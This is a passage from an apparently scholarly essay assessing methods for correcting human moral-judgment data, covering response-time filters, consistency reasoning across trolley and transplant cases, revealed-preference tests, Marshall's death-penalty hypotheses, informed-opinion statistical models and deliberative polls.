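Peter Railton, who earlier proposed the fully informed adviser, defended intuition in 2014 by comparing it to a learned skill. An experienced nurse may sense that a family is pressuring a patient before being able to say why. On Railton's view, the feeling comes from a system that uses experience to form expectations about how people will act and feel, and adjusts when those expectations fail, rather than from a primitive alarm. A quick judgment can therefore draw on more information than the person could put into words, and someone who insists on having reasons first may discard that information.

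Skills require practice and feedback. Most people get plenty of both with lying, breaking promises and neglecting friends, so Railton's defense of trained intuition covers many of the everyday items in ETHICS. It is less convincing for kidney allocation, and hardly anyone has practiced choosing whom a self-driving car should hit. Greene would largely agree. In a 2014 paper, he compared the mind to a camera whose automatic settings work well for ordinary shots but which needs manual control in unusual conditions. The two still disagree about how far trained intuition extends to new cases, but neither view supports always preferring quick judgments or always preferring slow ones.

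Moral feedback can also train people badly. People can receive years of approval for taking part in an injustice their society accepts, without the immediate correction a driver gets after misjudging a corner. Savulescu and colleagues cite the belief that women should be subordinate to men, which almost everyone held in some periods. People who grew up with that belief would have applied it quickly and confidently. The argument for slowing down is strongest for errors like this, provided people use the time to question the belief.

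### Rationalization

People often use extra time to defend what they already think. Participants in the study by Stanley and colleagues had the chance to reconsider, but favored the arguments for their first choice. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics* discusses how reasoning can help people behave immorally by giving them justifications for what they wanted to do anyway. In a survey, the transplant surgeon with a favorite patient might pick that patient after ten seconds and feel uneasy about it. Given three minutes, the surgeon might notice that the patient has young children, decide that dependents matter most, and report the same choice without feeling uneasy.

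Explanations are therefore poor evidence that reflection has worked. In research on *moral dumbfounding*, people keep condemning an act, such as the siblings' incest, after running out of reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued that many of these people did have a reason, such as that the act might cause harm, because they endorsed it when asked. *Reasons or rationalizations* replies that endorsing a reason doesn't show that it guided the judgment. Similarly, when raters write a sentence defending each label, a good sentence shows only that they can defend that label, and they could often defend the other one too.

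Slow judgments may also fail Rawls's requirement that verdicts be intuitive, a separate problem from bias. Someone who spends three minutes on the footbridge case has time to remember a theory and apply it. Total response time can't show whether they read the case quickly and then spent a long time applying a theory, or read it carefully and then judged intuitively.

One fairly neutral test of reflection is whether it removes influences that people themselves would reject. Reflection failed that test in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, where philosophers were no less sensitive to wording and order when they had to pause and think.

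### Keeping only the slow answers

Suppose half the answers in a dataset are hurried and half are slow, and a researcher deletes the hurried half. If people answer as they did in Suter and Hertwig's first experiment, approval of the high-conflict sacrifices rises from about 59 percent to 69 percent. If they answer as Tinghög and colleagues' participants did, approval of pushing the man falls from 20 percent to 15 percent. If the effects are as small as Rehren's average, the figures hardly change and the researcher has lost half the data. Nobody can predict from the published experiments which way deleting hurried answers would shift the results for a new set of questions.

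These calculations also flatter the rule, because the experimenters assigned people to answer quickly or slowly at random. In ordinary surveys, respondents set their own pace, and a slow answer often means that the choice was close. Baron and colleagues modeled this in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, treating dilemmas like test questions of varying difficulty:

P(utilitarian answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

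Here a is a person's tendency to give utilitarian answers, and d is how strongly the dilemma discourages such answers. People took longest to answer when a and d were about equal, where the formula gives each answer a 50 percent chance. They answered faster when a was much higher or lower than d, whether they approved or refused.

A filter for slow answers would therefore keep the judgments on which people are closest to undecided. It would also favor departures from a person's usual choice, which took longer in the kidney surveys by Boerstler and colleagues. Suppose that, on disputed pairs, a respondent gives their usual answer 86 times and departs from it 14 times. If the filter keeps 43 of the usual answers and 9 of the departures, the share of departures rises from 14 to 17 percent, and the respondent looks less consistent. The filter would also delete many of the easy cases, which people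 answer quickly, confidently and almost unanimously, and which produce the judgments Rawls trusted most.

A minimum response time is still a sensible way to catch people who can't have read the question. Beyond that, a researcher who wants reflective answers should make a random half of the respondents wait before answering. Any systematic difference between the halves then comes from the pause, not from some respondents being slower or some cases being harder.

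## Experiments on consistency: revising a verdict after a conflicting case

Instead of giving people a pause to think about the same case, researchers can show them a second case, which can give them a reason to change their minds. Someone who gives different verdicts on two similar cases may notice the conflict and revise one verdict. This is called *consistency reasoning*. It looks like the most neutral way to correct a moral judgment because the standard seems to come from the respondent's own answers rather than from the researcher.

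### Three ways out of a conflict

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described the process in a 2012 article, *Moral Reasoning on the Ground*. Peter Singer's best-known argument is a good example of it. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid ruining a pair of shoes. Most also think it permissible to spend money on themselves that could have saved a child overseas. Singer asks what the difference is. A person who can't find one is committed to three statements:

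1. Letting the child in the pond drown is wrong.
2. Keeping the money is permissible.
3. The two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally.

The two verdicts don't contradict each other, since they are about different acts. The conflict appears only when the person adds the third statement, the *no-relevant-difference premise*. The three statements can't all be true, but the person can restore consistency by rejecting any one of them, which means condemning keeping the money, excusing the passerby at the pond, or finding a relevant difference after all. Singer condemns keeping the money, but excusing the passerby would be just as consistent.

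Finding a difference takes some work, because it has to hold up in other cases. A person might say that the overseas child is far away. But if they would think it wrong not to press a nearby button that could save a distant child, distance can't excuse them. They might then point out that thousands of other people could also help the overseas child, but they would have to test that difference the same way.

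Campbell and Kumar think people are fairly good at revising a moral verdict when another case conflicts with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes their view as an optimistic response to evidence that fast and slow thinking produce conflicting verdicts, since comparing cases gives people a way to deal with the conflict. But according to *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2020), most defenders of reasoning from cases don't say clearly how they resolve inconsistencies. Experiments can at least show which way ordinary people resolve them.

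### A case against a principle

A case can also conflict with a general principle. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used the principle that in life-or-death situations people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives." Most people agree with this principle, often strongly, but nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

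In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories, and for some of them the last story was the transplant case. They then rated several statements, including the principle, on an unmarked slider scored from 0 to 100. About six hours later, 67 of them rated the principle again. Among these 67, people who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

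A second experiment, with 117 people who completed both parts, tested whether the change depended on asking about the principle immediately. Horne and colleagues asked some participants both immediately and after a delay. In this group, a randomly chosen person who had not read the transplant case had about an 80 percent chance of agreeing with the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had read it. (If the case made no difference, the chance would be 50 percent.) Among participants asked only after the delay, the chance was 67 percent. This smaller effect is still significant, and it is hard to explain as an attempt to look consistent, since these people had no earlier rating to match and had seen many unrelated stories.

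Horne and colleagues conclude that people revised a moral belief. In a footnote, they raise the possibility that some participants had not thought of "whatever means necessary" as including murder. For these participants, the transplant case may have clarified what the sentence meant, and they may never have believed the principle in its strict sense. Either explanation would account for the effect lasting six hours. A researcher could test between these explanations by stating outright that the principle covers killing an innocent person and checking whether the transplant case still lowers agreement.

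Six hours is also a short time, and the experiments don't show what anyone believed a week later. People who have reversed a verdict once are especially likely to reverse it again, so a revision that lasts six hours may not be permanent. Only about a third of participants returned in each experiment, but those who dropped out had given similar ratings at first, which makes it less likely that the people who returned were unusual.

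Participants in these experiments revised their belief in the principle rather than their judgment of the case, but Horne and colleagues had chosen a case on which nearly everyone agrees. They acknowledge that people with strong convictions, especially publicly expressed ones, might instead deny that the case is an example of the principle.

### Why one verdict changes and the other doesn't

When two cases conflict, people often give the same verdict on one of them regardless of which comes first. Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, called the mechanisms behind such order effects "still opaque." Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, proposed an explanation based on how people picture the chain of events.

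In Switch, diverting the train saves the people on the main track and separately kills the person on the side track. If the train stopped before reaching that person, the others would still be safe, so a reader can see the act mainly as a rescue or mainly as a killing. In Push, the man's death is part of how the others are saved, so a reader can't explain the rescue without including the killing. Reading Push first draws attention to the killing, which the reader can then also see in Switch, while reading Switch first draws attention to the rescue, which the reader still can't separate from the killing in Push.

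The explanation also applies to a case called PosPush, in which someone pushes three people out of a train's path and the train goes on to kill one person farther down the track. Because the rescue comes first, considering Push should have little effect on how people judge PosPush, but considering PosPush should make Switch look better. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested these predictions in three online experiments, asking whether someone should carry out each act, from 1 ("certainly no") to 6 ("certainly yes"). Three people were in danger in every case.

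| Pair | Case | Average when first | Average when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch (172 people) | Push | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| | Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| PosPush and Switch (135 people) | PosPush | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| | Switch | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| Push and PosPush (138 people) | Push | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| | PosPush | 4.27 | 4.34 |

Only the ratings of Switch changed: they fell sharply after Push and rose slightly after PosPush, though the rise was not quite significant by the usual two-sided test. Push and PosPush didn't affect each other, which counts against the idea that a bad feeling simply carries over from one story to the next. It also shows that people don't demand the same verdict whenever the same numbers of people live and die.

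The pattern also appeared in a fourth experiment, in which 532 people judged stories about a fire, a shark and poison gas instead of trains. The average rating for harming someone as a means of rescue was about 2.6 whether that story came first or second. The average rating for harming someone as a side effect fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when that story came second, even when the first story was about a different kind of danger.

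Schwitzgebel and Cushman had suggested a simpler explanation: people want their verdicts to match, so a strong verdict overrides a weak one. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested a version of this by raising the number of people in danger to 1,000. This moved the rating for Push to 3.08, close to the middle of the scale, and the rating for Switch to 4.94, close to the top. If verdicts near the middle are the ones that change, Switch should now have influenced Push. But Push still lowered the rating for Switch, to 3.66, while Switch did not significantly change the rating for Push.

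This result is less decisive than it looks, because people can hold firm views even when their average answer is near the middle. Answers to the new version of Push had a standard deviation of 1.69, almost exactly what it would be if people chose each of the six points equally often. Many participants must have held a definite view for or against pushing. To test the explanation properly, a researcher would have to ask each person how confident they were.

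In 2016, Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed a broader account that treats moral reasoning as a search for coherence. On their view, a person's verdicts, principles, factual beliefs and feelings about the people involved support or oppose one another, and the mind settles on the combination that fits together best. Any of these can change the others, so a person may revise a principle to fit a verdict as well as the reverse.

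Suppose, as an invented example, that someone rejects pushing with a strength of 5, approves of switching with a strength of 2, and believes the cases are alike with a strength of 3. The smallest change that restores coherence is to stop approving of switching. If the belief that the cases are alike had a strength of only 1, the person would give that up instead and keep both verdicts. The account also allows a less defensible solution, in which the person changes their beliefs about the facts, perhaps by coming to doubt that the man's body would stop the train.

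This coherence account covers the three ways to resolve a conflict and fits the transplant experiments, in which a firm verdict lowered agreement with a principle. But unless researchers measure the strengths beforehand, they can choose numbers afterward to fit any result. Coherence also favors strong verdicts whether or not they are correct, including confident support for an injustice that a society accepts.

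The evidence only partly shows whether the order of cases determines which verdict people keep. The verdict on Push is the same in both orders, but the usual verdict on Switch holds fully only when Switch comes first. People who read Switch first might also want to change that answer after reading Push, but they weren't asked to reconsider in these experiments. Some of the inconsistency recorded in surveys may therefore come from respondents who would have corrected it if they could have gone back.

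### Judging two cases together

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) showed people both cases at once. On one track, a switch would open a trapdor and drop a man in front of a boxcar, killing him but saving five workers. On another, a switch would divert a second boxcar toward one worker, killing him but saving three others. Neither act required touching the victim, but the cases differed in how he died and how many people were saved.

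The researchers recruited 300 people. One group saw only the trapdoor, another saw only the diversion, and the third saw both but had time to use only one of the two switches. Each possible answer in the third group fits a different principle. The principle of saving the most lives favors the trapdoor. The principle of double effect favors the diversion, because the death it causes is a side effect. A ban on causing any harm favors doing nothing.

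When participants judged each act alone, 75.5 percent chose to divert the boxcar and 41 percent chose to drop the man. When participants judged the acts together, 45 percent chose to drop the man, 37 percent chose to do nothing, and 18 percent, the smallest share, chose to divert the boxcar. Two further samples, totaling 510 people after screening, showed much the same pattern, whether participants were asked what they would do or what they should do.

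Barak-Corren and Bazerman infer that people reject the principle of double effect when they have to compare the cases, partly because few can put it into words. They cite earlier research in which a large majority of participants could not justify their different verdicts on the two kinds of case. But their figures show a weaker effect than this suggests. If 75.5 percent approve of diverting and 41 percent of dropping, at least 34.5 percent must approve only of diverting. The 18 percent who still diverted the boxcar could therefore be as many as half of those who had originally distinguished between the two acts.

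More people also did nothing, 37 percent compared with 24.5 percent in the group that saw only the diversion. This increase just missed significance in the first experiment but was significant in the pooled later samples. Some of these people may have generalized from the trapdoor to a ban on all harm, while others may have wanted to avoid a horrible decision. Of the 62 people who did nothing in the later samples, 37 picked the trapdoor as their second choice and 20 picked the diversion. A survey that leaves out the option of doing nothing will therefore make the public look more utilitarian than one that includes it.

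In the last experiment, participants rated how moral each act was. People who saw only one case rated the diversion higher than the trapdoor, 6.0 versus 5.0 out of 10. People who compared the cases directly rated the trapdoor slightly more moral, by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. Comparing cases made people more consistent, but some did so by accepting both acts and others by rejecting both.

### Testing a whole set of choices

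Trolley experiments, which make people look inconsistent, offer only extreme options and compare cases whose similarity is disputed. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by using one story many times with different numbers. In the story, Country A is certain to win a war. It can fight on with conventional weapons, which kills soldiers, or bomb civilians, which makes the enemy surrender sooner. Respondents could choose to kill no civilians or as many as it took to end the war at once, and they could often choose a number in between.

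Let C be the number of civilians whose deaths would end the war at once, and S the number of soldiers who will die if nobody bombs them. If country A spares c of those civilians, the number of soldiers it saves is

s = S − (S/C) × c

Guzmán and colleagues used a *revealed-preference test*, which economists developed to study shoppers, to check whether a person's choices are consistent. A person who picks one option over another reveals that they rank it at least as high. The test, known as the generalized axiom of revealed preference, requires that if some choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that x is at least as right as y, no other choice implies that y is more right than x.

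Two choices can be enough for a violation. Each option in the table lists the millions of civilians spared, then the millions of soldiers saved.

| Option | War 1 (C = 4, S = 6) | War 2 (C = 2, S = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Spare every civilian | 4, 0 | **2, 0** (chosen) |
| Spare half | 2, 3 | 1, 3.5 |
| Spare none | **0, 6** (chosen) | 0, 7 |

In War 1, this person prefers (0, 6) to (2, 3). Since (2, 3) is better than (2, 0), which spares the same number of civilians but saves no soldiers, the person must also rank (0, 6) above (2, 0). In War 2, the person prefers (2, 0) to (0, 7). Since (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), the person must also rank (2, 0) above (0, 6), which contradicts the first ranking. In these choices, the person was willing to kill 4 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers, but not to kill 2 million to save 7 million.

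The 1,745 respondents, who had all passed two attention checks, judged 21 such wars in random order. Each could have made up to 152 violations, and random answers produced a median of 61. Yet 71 percent of respondents made none in the basic version of the story, and 94 percent made seven or fewer. Even among people who chose a compromise at least once, 59 percent made none. People can evidently make consistent moral trade-offs when the cases differ only in their numbers.

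Guzmán and colleagues argue that intuition must be responsible for the consistency, because a person reasoning consciously would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But a simple rule can also produce consistent answers, without any memory of earlier ones. Someone who always spares half the civilians, rounding aside, will never violate the axiom, because the midpoint of every such line gives the largest value of c × s. Not everyone can have used this rule, since respondents on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, passing the test doesn't show what kind of thinking produced the answers. Joshua Greene objected that his dual-process theory allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that the theory can't explain compromises that are also consistent.

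The test is even less informative about whether the answers are right. A person can pass perfectly by killing the maximum number of civilians in all 21 wars or by never killing any. Altogether, 367 respondents gave the same extreme answer every time. A filter based on this test would keep both groups and remove some people who weighed both kinds of lives but answered inconsistently once or twice.

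The test also depends on a judgment about which cases are alike. Each respondent saw the wars a second time with one fact changed, so that either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered, and 78 percent changed at least some of their answers. In the researchers' model, the average respondent's weight on civilians was 0.61 in the basic version, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, where 0.5 means equal concern for both groups. Guzmán and colleagues counted violations separately for each version because they considered consent morally relevant. A researcher who thought consent irrelevant could have pooled all the answers and found many more contradictions.

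### Repairing inconsistent data automatically

A program that makes a dataset consistent also has to judge which cases are alike, and then choose which answers to change. Suppose 1,000 respondents answer like the people in Barak-Corren and Bazerman's first experiment, with 410 approving of both the trapdoor and the diversion, 345 approving of only the diversion and 245 approving of neither. If the program requires matching verdicts, it has to decide how to handle the 345. The table shows the predictions under each policy when people can use only one switch, assuming that those who approve of both acts save the larger group.

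| Treatment of the 345 | Drop the man | Divert the boxcar | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change them to approve of both | 75.5% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Change them to approve of neither | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Leave their answers alone | 41% | 34.5% | 24.5% |
| What people actually chose | 45% | 18% | 37% |

Both repairs make the data fully consistent, but their estimates of the share of people who would drop the man differ by 34.5 percentage points. Neither repair accurately predicts what people did when they faced the conflict themselves, and the unrepaired answers come closer than either.

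If the program changes as few answers as possible, its result depends on how many cases of each kind the survey's designers wrote, so the rule is less neutral than it may sound. With one case of each kind, the program can make an inconsistent respondent consistent by changing either answer. With three cases like Switch and one like Push, it will overturn the verdict on Push, which Wiegmann and Waldmann's participants held on to in every experiment. With the proportions reversed, it will overturn the verdict on Switch.

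Researchers can make this kind of repair unintentionally, by leaving a distinction out of a model. If a Bradley–Terry model includes the number of deaths but not whether someone dies as a means or as a side effect, it cannot distinguish Push from Switch. Its estimate will fall between the two verdicts, and it will treat the remaining disagreement as random variation.

Asking respondents to explain the difference is also an unfair test, since many people can't say what they are responding to. The philosopher Frances Kamm advises her colleagues not to dismiss a verdict just because it conflicts with a simple principle, but to look for a less obvious principle that fits all their verdicts. A program that accepts only differences people can state will favor simple rules, such as saving the most lives or never causing harm.

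Software is better suited to finding conflicts than to resolving them. It could show a respondent both cases together, in random order, and let them change either verdict or keep both, with or without a reason. The experiments on joint judgment suggest that seeing the cases together would change some answers, so the researcher should keep the original answers as well as the revised ones. If respondents are no longer available, the researcher can correct the data under each plausible assumption about which cases are alike and report how far the results differ.

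## Information experiments and estimates of informed opinion

Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew how it worked. Testing a prediction like this requires either informing people or estimating what they would say if they were informed, because people can't learn missing facts by pausing to reflect or considering a conflicting case.

Researchers have drawn three claims, called the *Marshall hypotheses*, from Marshall's 1972 opinion: Americans know almost nothing about capital punishment, informed people would reject it, and the facts would have little effect on *retributivists*, who support executions because they think murderers deserve to die. Marshall did not count the retributivists against his prediction, because he held that retribution alone was not a legitimate purpose of punishment. That is a moral position, which information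 about the death penalty could not establish. If most supporters are retributivists, a fully informed public might keep the penalty, and Marshall could reach his conclusion only by disregarding the retributivists' reasons.

### Testing Marshall's prediction

In *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, Vidmar and Sarat (1976) asked 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, about the death penalty and had each of them read one of four essays. One essay argued that executions do little to deter murder. Another described discrimination, botched executions and the mental strain of years on death row. A third combined the two, and the fourth, for comparison, was on an unrelated topic. Support fell substantially among people who read about the death penalty, but the essays did not bring a majority to oppose it, and strong retributivists hardly changed their views.

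Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who extend Marshall's idea to kidney allocation, write that this study confirmed it. That overstates the result, since Marshall predicted rejection and the study found only that support weakened. But Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, point out that the experiment lasted only an hour and left no time for reflection or discussion, so a longer one might have had a larger effect.

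Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981), in *Informed public opinion and death penalty attitudes*, ran a longer experiment in which Canadian students read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then discussed the subject in groups. Opposition to the death penalty rose from about 33 percent to 71 percent among these students, while support in a comparison group held steady or rose slightly. But only 39 students took part, and the researchers did not assign them to the two groups at random. The percentages are consistent with an informed group of 21 students, which would make the whole shift eight people.

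Larger studies found smaller effects. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) compared 190 students in Alabama who took a 40-hour course on the death penalty with 82 who took other courses. Support fell modestly among those who took the course, and most of them still favored the penalty at the end.

Even that modest effect may not last. In a follow-up also titled *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, Bohm, Vogel and Maisto (1993) sent questionnaires to 120 former students about two and three years after such a course, and 88 percent replied. Bohm and Vogel (2004) report in *More Than Ten Years After* that general support for the death penalty had dropped significantly during the course but was back at its original level by the time of the follow-up.

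The students may have returned to their earlier opinions because they forgot what they had learned, in which case their opinion at the end of the course was the informed one. Or they may have remembered the facts and supported executions anyway, in which case something else about the course had temporarily swayed them, perhaps the instructor, who in several of these studies had announced his opposition to the death penalty. A researcher could test which explanation is right by repeating the knowledge test along with the opinion question.

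The evidence on whether information changes retributivists' views is mixed. In Alabama, death penalty supporters who cared less about retribution became significantly less supportive, but those who cared most about it did not. *Can information change public opinion*, a study of a six-week course, found retributivists no more resistant than other students. Clarke and colleagues argue that because retributivists want guilty people to die, evidence that courts condemn the innocent should count against the death penalty even by retributivist standards. In a small pilot study, an essay on wrongful convictions reduced support at every initial level of support, though usually not by much.

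Many death penalty supporters already take into account the risk of executing innocent people. When Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed 500 Californians for a 1983 article, about 46 percent of supporters believed that innocent people had been executed. Most respondents also said they would keep their view even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Hypothetical questions like this are an easy substitute for informing people. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI developers to rely less on raw human preferences. They consider hypothetical questions an improvement, but only a partial one, because the answers still depend on what people already believe. People may also predict their own reactions badly.

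Whoever writes the essay participants read has some control over the result. *Testing Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis* describes an experiment in which 187 undergraduates received information that either supported or opposed the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed, but supporters did not change significantly. On that evidence alone, information moves opinion toward the death penalty, the opposite of what Marshall predicted.

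Even accurate facts can mislead readers. The essay by Clarke and colleagues compared exonerations with executions, and the research they relied on found one exoneration for every five to seven executions. Because courts impose many more death sentences than states carry out, this ratio doesn't measure the share of condemned prisoners who are innocent, but a hasty reader could think it does.

### Estimating opinion without informing anyone

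Courses and essays reach few people, so political scientists have developed the *informed-opinion estimate*, which uses statistics to estimate what a whole population would think if everyone knew the relevant facts. In 1996 Larry Bartels applied it to US presidential elections, and in 1998 Scott Althaus applied it to opinions on policy.

The researcher needs a survey that records each person's opinion, personal characteristics and score on a factual quiz, and then fits a formula such as

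ln [P / (1 − P)] = a + bK + c·X + K(d·X)

P is the probability that a person supports the policy, K is the person's quiz score, and X is a list of characteristics such as age, income and religion. The researcher chooses the numbers a, b, c and d that best fit people's real answers. The last term is an *interaction*, which allows the effect of knowledge to vary with these characteristics. Next, the researcher changes everyone's K to the highest score, leaves X unchanged, and calculates a new P for each person. The average of these new probabilities is the informed-opinion estimate.

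An invented example with two groups of equal size shows what this achieves.

| Group | Share informed | Support among the informed | Support among the rest | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 50% | 34% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 70% | 68% |

Raw support is 51 percent, halfway between 34 and 68 percent. To estimate informed opinion, the researcher assumes that everyone in A would answer like A's informed members and everyone in B like B's. Estimated support is then halfway between 30 and 60 percent, or 45 percent, which is no longer a majority.

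A researcher who simply dropped the uninformed would get 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 percent. Of the 15-point fall from the raw figure, only 6 points come from the difference knowledge makes within each group. The other 9 arise because dropping the uninformed removes most of group B, cutting its share from half to a fifth. A formula that included knowledge but no personal characteristics would also give 36 percent, because it would predict the same informed answer for everyone.

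The corrected estimate is less precise than the raw one because, in a survey of 1,000 people, the 100 informed members of B have to represent all 500. Its 95 percent margin of error is about 5 points, compared with about 3 for raw support.

Real corrections are often of a similar size. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) reports in *The case for modelled democracy* that in Althaus's later work the average change was 12.8 percentage points for individuals but only 6.5 for the public as a whole, as expected if some changes canceled out. On abortion, the average individual change was 14.6 points. Correction changed the collective preference on nearly half of the governance questions. Bartels estimated that incumbent presidents do almost 5 points better than they would with fully informed voters, though full information would not have changed the winner in any of the six elections he studied.

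### Knowledge or something else

These estimates assume that informed and uninformed people with the same recorded characteristics differ in no other way that affects their opinions. Suppose that the informed members of group B are also less religious, that the survey didn't ask about religion, and that religion explains the whole 10-point gap between them and the rest of B. Teaching B the facts would then leave its support at 68 percent. The correct estimate for the population would be 49 percent instead of 45, and nothing in the survey would reveal the mistake.

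Ahlstrom-Vij's own example shows how much an estimate of informed opinion can depend on one characteristic. He used a 2017 survey of British voters to estimate how they would have voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union if they had all been fully informed.

| Characteristics in the model | Estimated informed support for Remain | Change from the reported 49.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 |
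| Demographics only | 55.7% | +6.3 |
| Demographics, party, union membership and authoritarianism | 51.9% | +2.5 |

Ahlstrom-Vij emphasizes that the results of all three models favor Remain and suggests averaging the results of reasonable models, but adding authoritarianism halves the effect in his main model. He would rather leave it out, because information may influence whether an authoritarian disposition turns into a political opinion, and holding the disposition fixed would hide that influence. But he accepts that such dispositions are probably innate. If they make people both less interested in politics and more likely to vote Leave, omitting them would attribute some of their effect to ignorance.

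The survey measured authoritarianism with questions about respect for traditional values, tougher sentences and the death penalty. Marshall thought information could change opinions of this kind, which supports leaving them out. It is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether these opinions cause ignorance or partly result from it.

The model also required complete answers, which only 1,467 of the 2,194 respondents had given. This excluded a third of the sample, including everyone who reported not voting, although the method's main attraction is that it doesn't drop people. Ahlstrom-Vij included nonvoters in a separate model that allowed people to abstain, and informed support for Remain was almost the same, at 55 percent.

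### Which facts count

In these models, a fully informed person is someone with the highest score on a short quiz about matters such as who holds which office and what the main parties stand for. The British survey had six such questions, and Ahlstrom-Vij discarded two as too easy. Someone could answer all of them correctly and still not know whether leaving the European Union will raise food prices.

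Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who can answer such questions usually know much else about politics. He cites research by Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, who found that people well informed about one area of politics tend to be well informed about others, so the exact choice of questions makes little difference. This is a good reason to trust the quiz as a measure of who follows politics, but a weaker reason to think that those people know the facts relevant to a particular decision.

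Martin Gilens showed in 2001 that specific facts can change opinions even among people who know a lot about politics in general. He told survey respondents, for example, that crime had been falling or that foreign aid took up a tiny part of the federal budget, and some opinions changed. Raising everyone's score on a general knowledge quiz would not have reproduced that change. A researcher studying the death penalty should therefore ask about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, but must also decide which other facts to include and what to do where experts disagree. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, a study of 122 students, found that knowledge about cost, deterrence and the race of victims predicted changes in opinion but knowledge about innocence did not, so estimates of informed opinion could easily differ depending on which facts are included.

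A quiz also doesn't measure knowledge that comes from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry or face racism. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that the models preserve this knowledge by keeping each person's income, race and other characteristics fixed. This works only as far as those characteristics indicate the experience, and two people of the same age and income may have very different experience of prison or serious illness.

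### The case for acting on the estimates

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using these estimates to decide elections. Under what he calls *modelled democracy*, people would complete a long interview about politics instead of casting a ballot, and a statistical model would then estimate how the public would have voted if fully informed. Every adult would still take part, unlike in schemes that allow only people who can demonstrate competence to vote.

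Ahlstrom-Vij mainly argues that people's real preferences are their informed ones. In his example, a voter chooses between two economic policies that differ only in how much immigration they allow. The voter picks the one that allows less, believing it will help the economy, and later learns that it hurts it. If asked whether they really wanted that policy, the voter would say no. He adds that the voter would feel a kind of regret that they wouldn't feel about a stranger's identical mistake, because they had acted against their own preference.

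The argument is convincing for this voter, who wanted a stronger economy all along and was wrong only about how to get it. It doesn't apply to someone who wants less immigration for its own sake, or to a retributivist who has never cared about deterrence. If such a person's opinion changes after a course, their values may have changed. The model can't distinguish these cases, because it includes people's choices and quiz scores but not their reasons.

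Another objection is that well-informed people are often the most partisan, so the model may predict how voters would answer if they followed their party more closely. Ahlstrom-Vij replies, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller, that informed people rely on politicians who share their basic values and are better at rejecting messages that conflict with those values. That may be a sensible way to choose a party, but if informed people learned their opinions from party leaders, the gap between their opinions and those of uninformed people doesn't measure the effect of facts alone.

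The philosopher David Estlund worries that educated people might share an unidentified bias that outweighs the benefits of their education, and that a reasonable citizen could therefore refuse to be governed by their views. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that his models use direct measures of knowledge rather than education as a proxy. He adds that if the mere possibility of hidden bias were enough to reject a system, no election would be legitimate either, since turnout and district boundaries also distort results. He is right that certainty is too much to ask, but the British example shows more than a mere possibility of bias, because including one plausible variable halved the estimated effect. Officials can also settle a disputed election by recounting the ballots, but there is no comparable procedure for deciding which variables belong in a model.

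Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* raises a different concern, that civic life consists of taking responsibility with other people as well as making decisions. A perfect estimate of informed opinion would still leave citizens without that practice. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* describes a milder use of the same models that avoids much of this problem. Voters would learn how an informed version of themselves would probably vote and consider that when casting their own ballots.

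### Informing real people

A *deliberative poll*, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, uses actual participants instead of a simulation. The organizers survey a representative sample of the public, then give the participants balanced information and let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, usually over a few days. They then survey the participants again. The students in Vidmar and Dittenhoffer's experiment went through a similar process, though they were not a representative sample.

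Because the same people answer before and after the briefing and discussion, researchers don't have to assume that uninformed people, once informed, would agree with informed people who resemble them. Participants can ask about facts the organizers left out and explain afterward why they changed their minds. But the organizers choose the briefing and the experts, and a confident speaker can sway a small group without adding any facts.

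Uneven attendance can also distort the result. If 60 percent of the people invited from group A take part but only 30 percent from group B, A will supply two-thirds of the participants. Even if the briefing works perfectly, support at the end will be 40 percent instead of 45, unless the organizers give B's members more weight.

Althaus objects that a few days are too short to make anyone truly informed, because well-informed people also have ways of interpreting political news that take much longer to develop. The relapse among Bohm's students partly supports this doubt about short-term learning. But the objection is an odd one to make in defense of models that identify informed people by a handful of quiz questions.

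In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting a small deliberating group make decisions requires everyone else to "blindly defer" to it. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) replies that the public could examine the group's proposals, for instance if an elected chamber also had to consider them. Lafont's objection applies more strongly to a simulated informed public, which doesn't exist and can't answer questions. It matters less when the result is used only as evidence, because nobody has to obey it.

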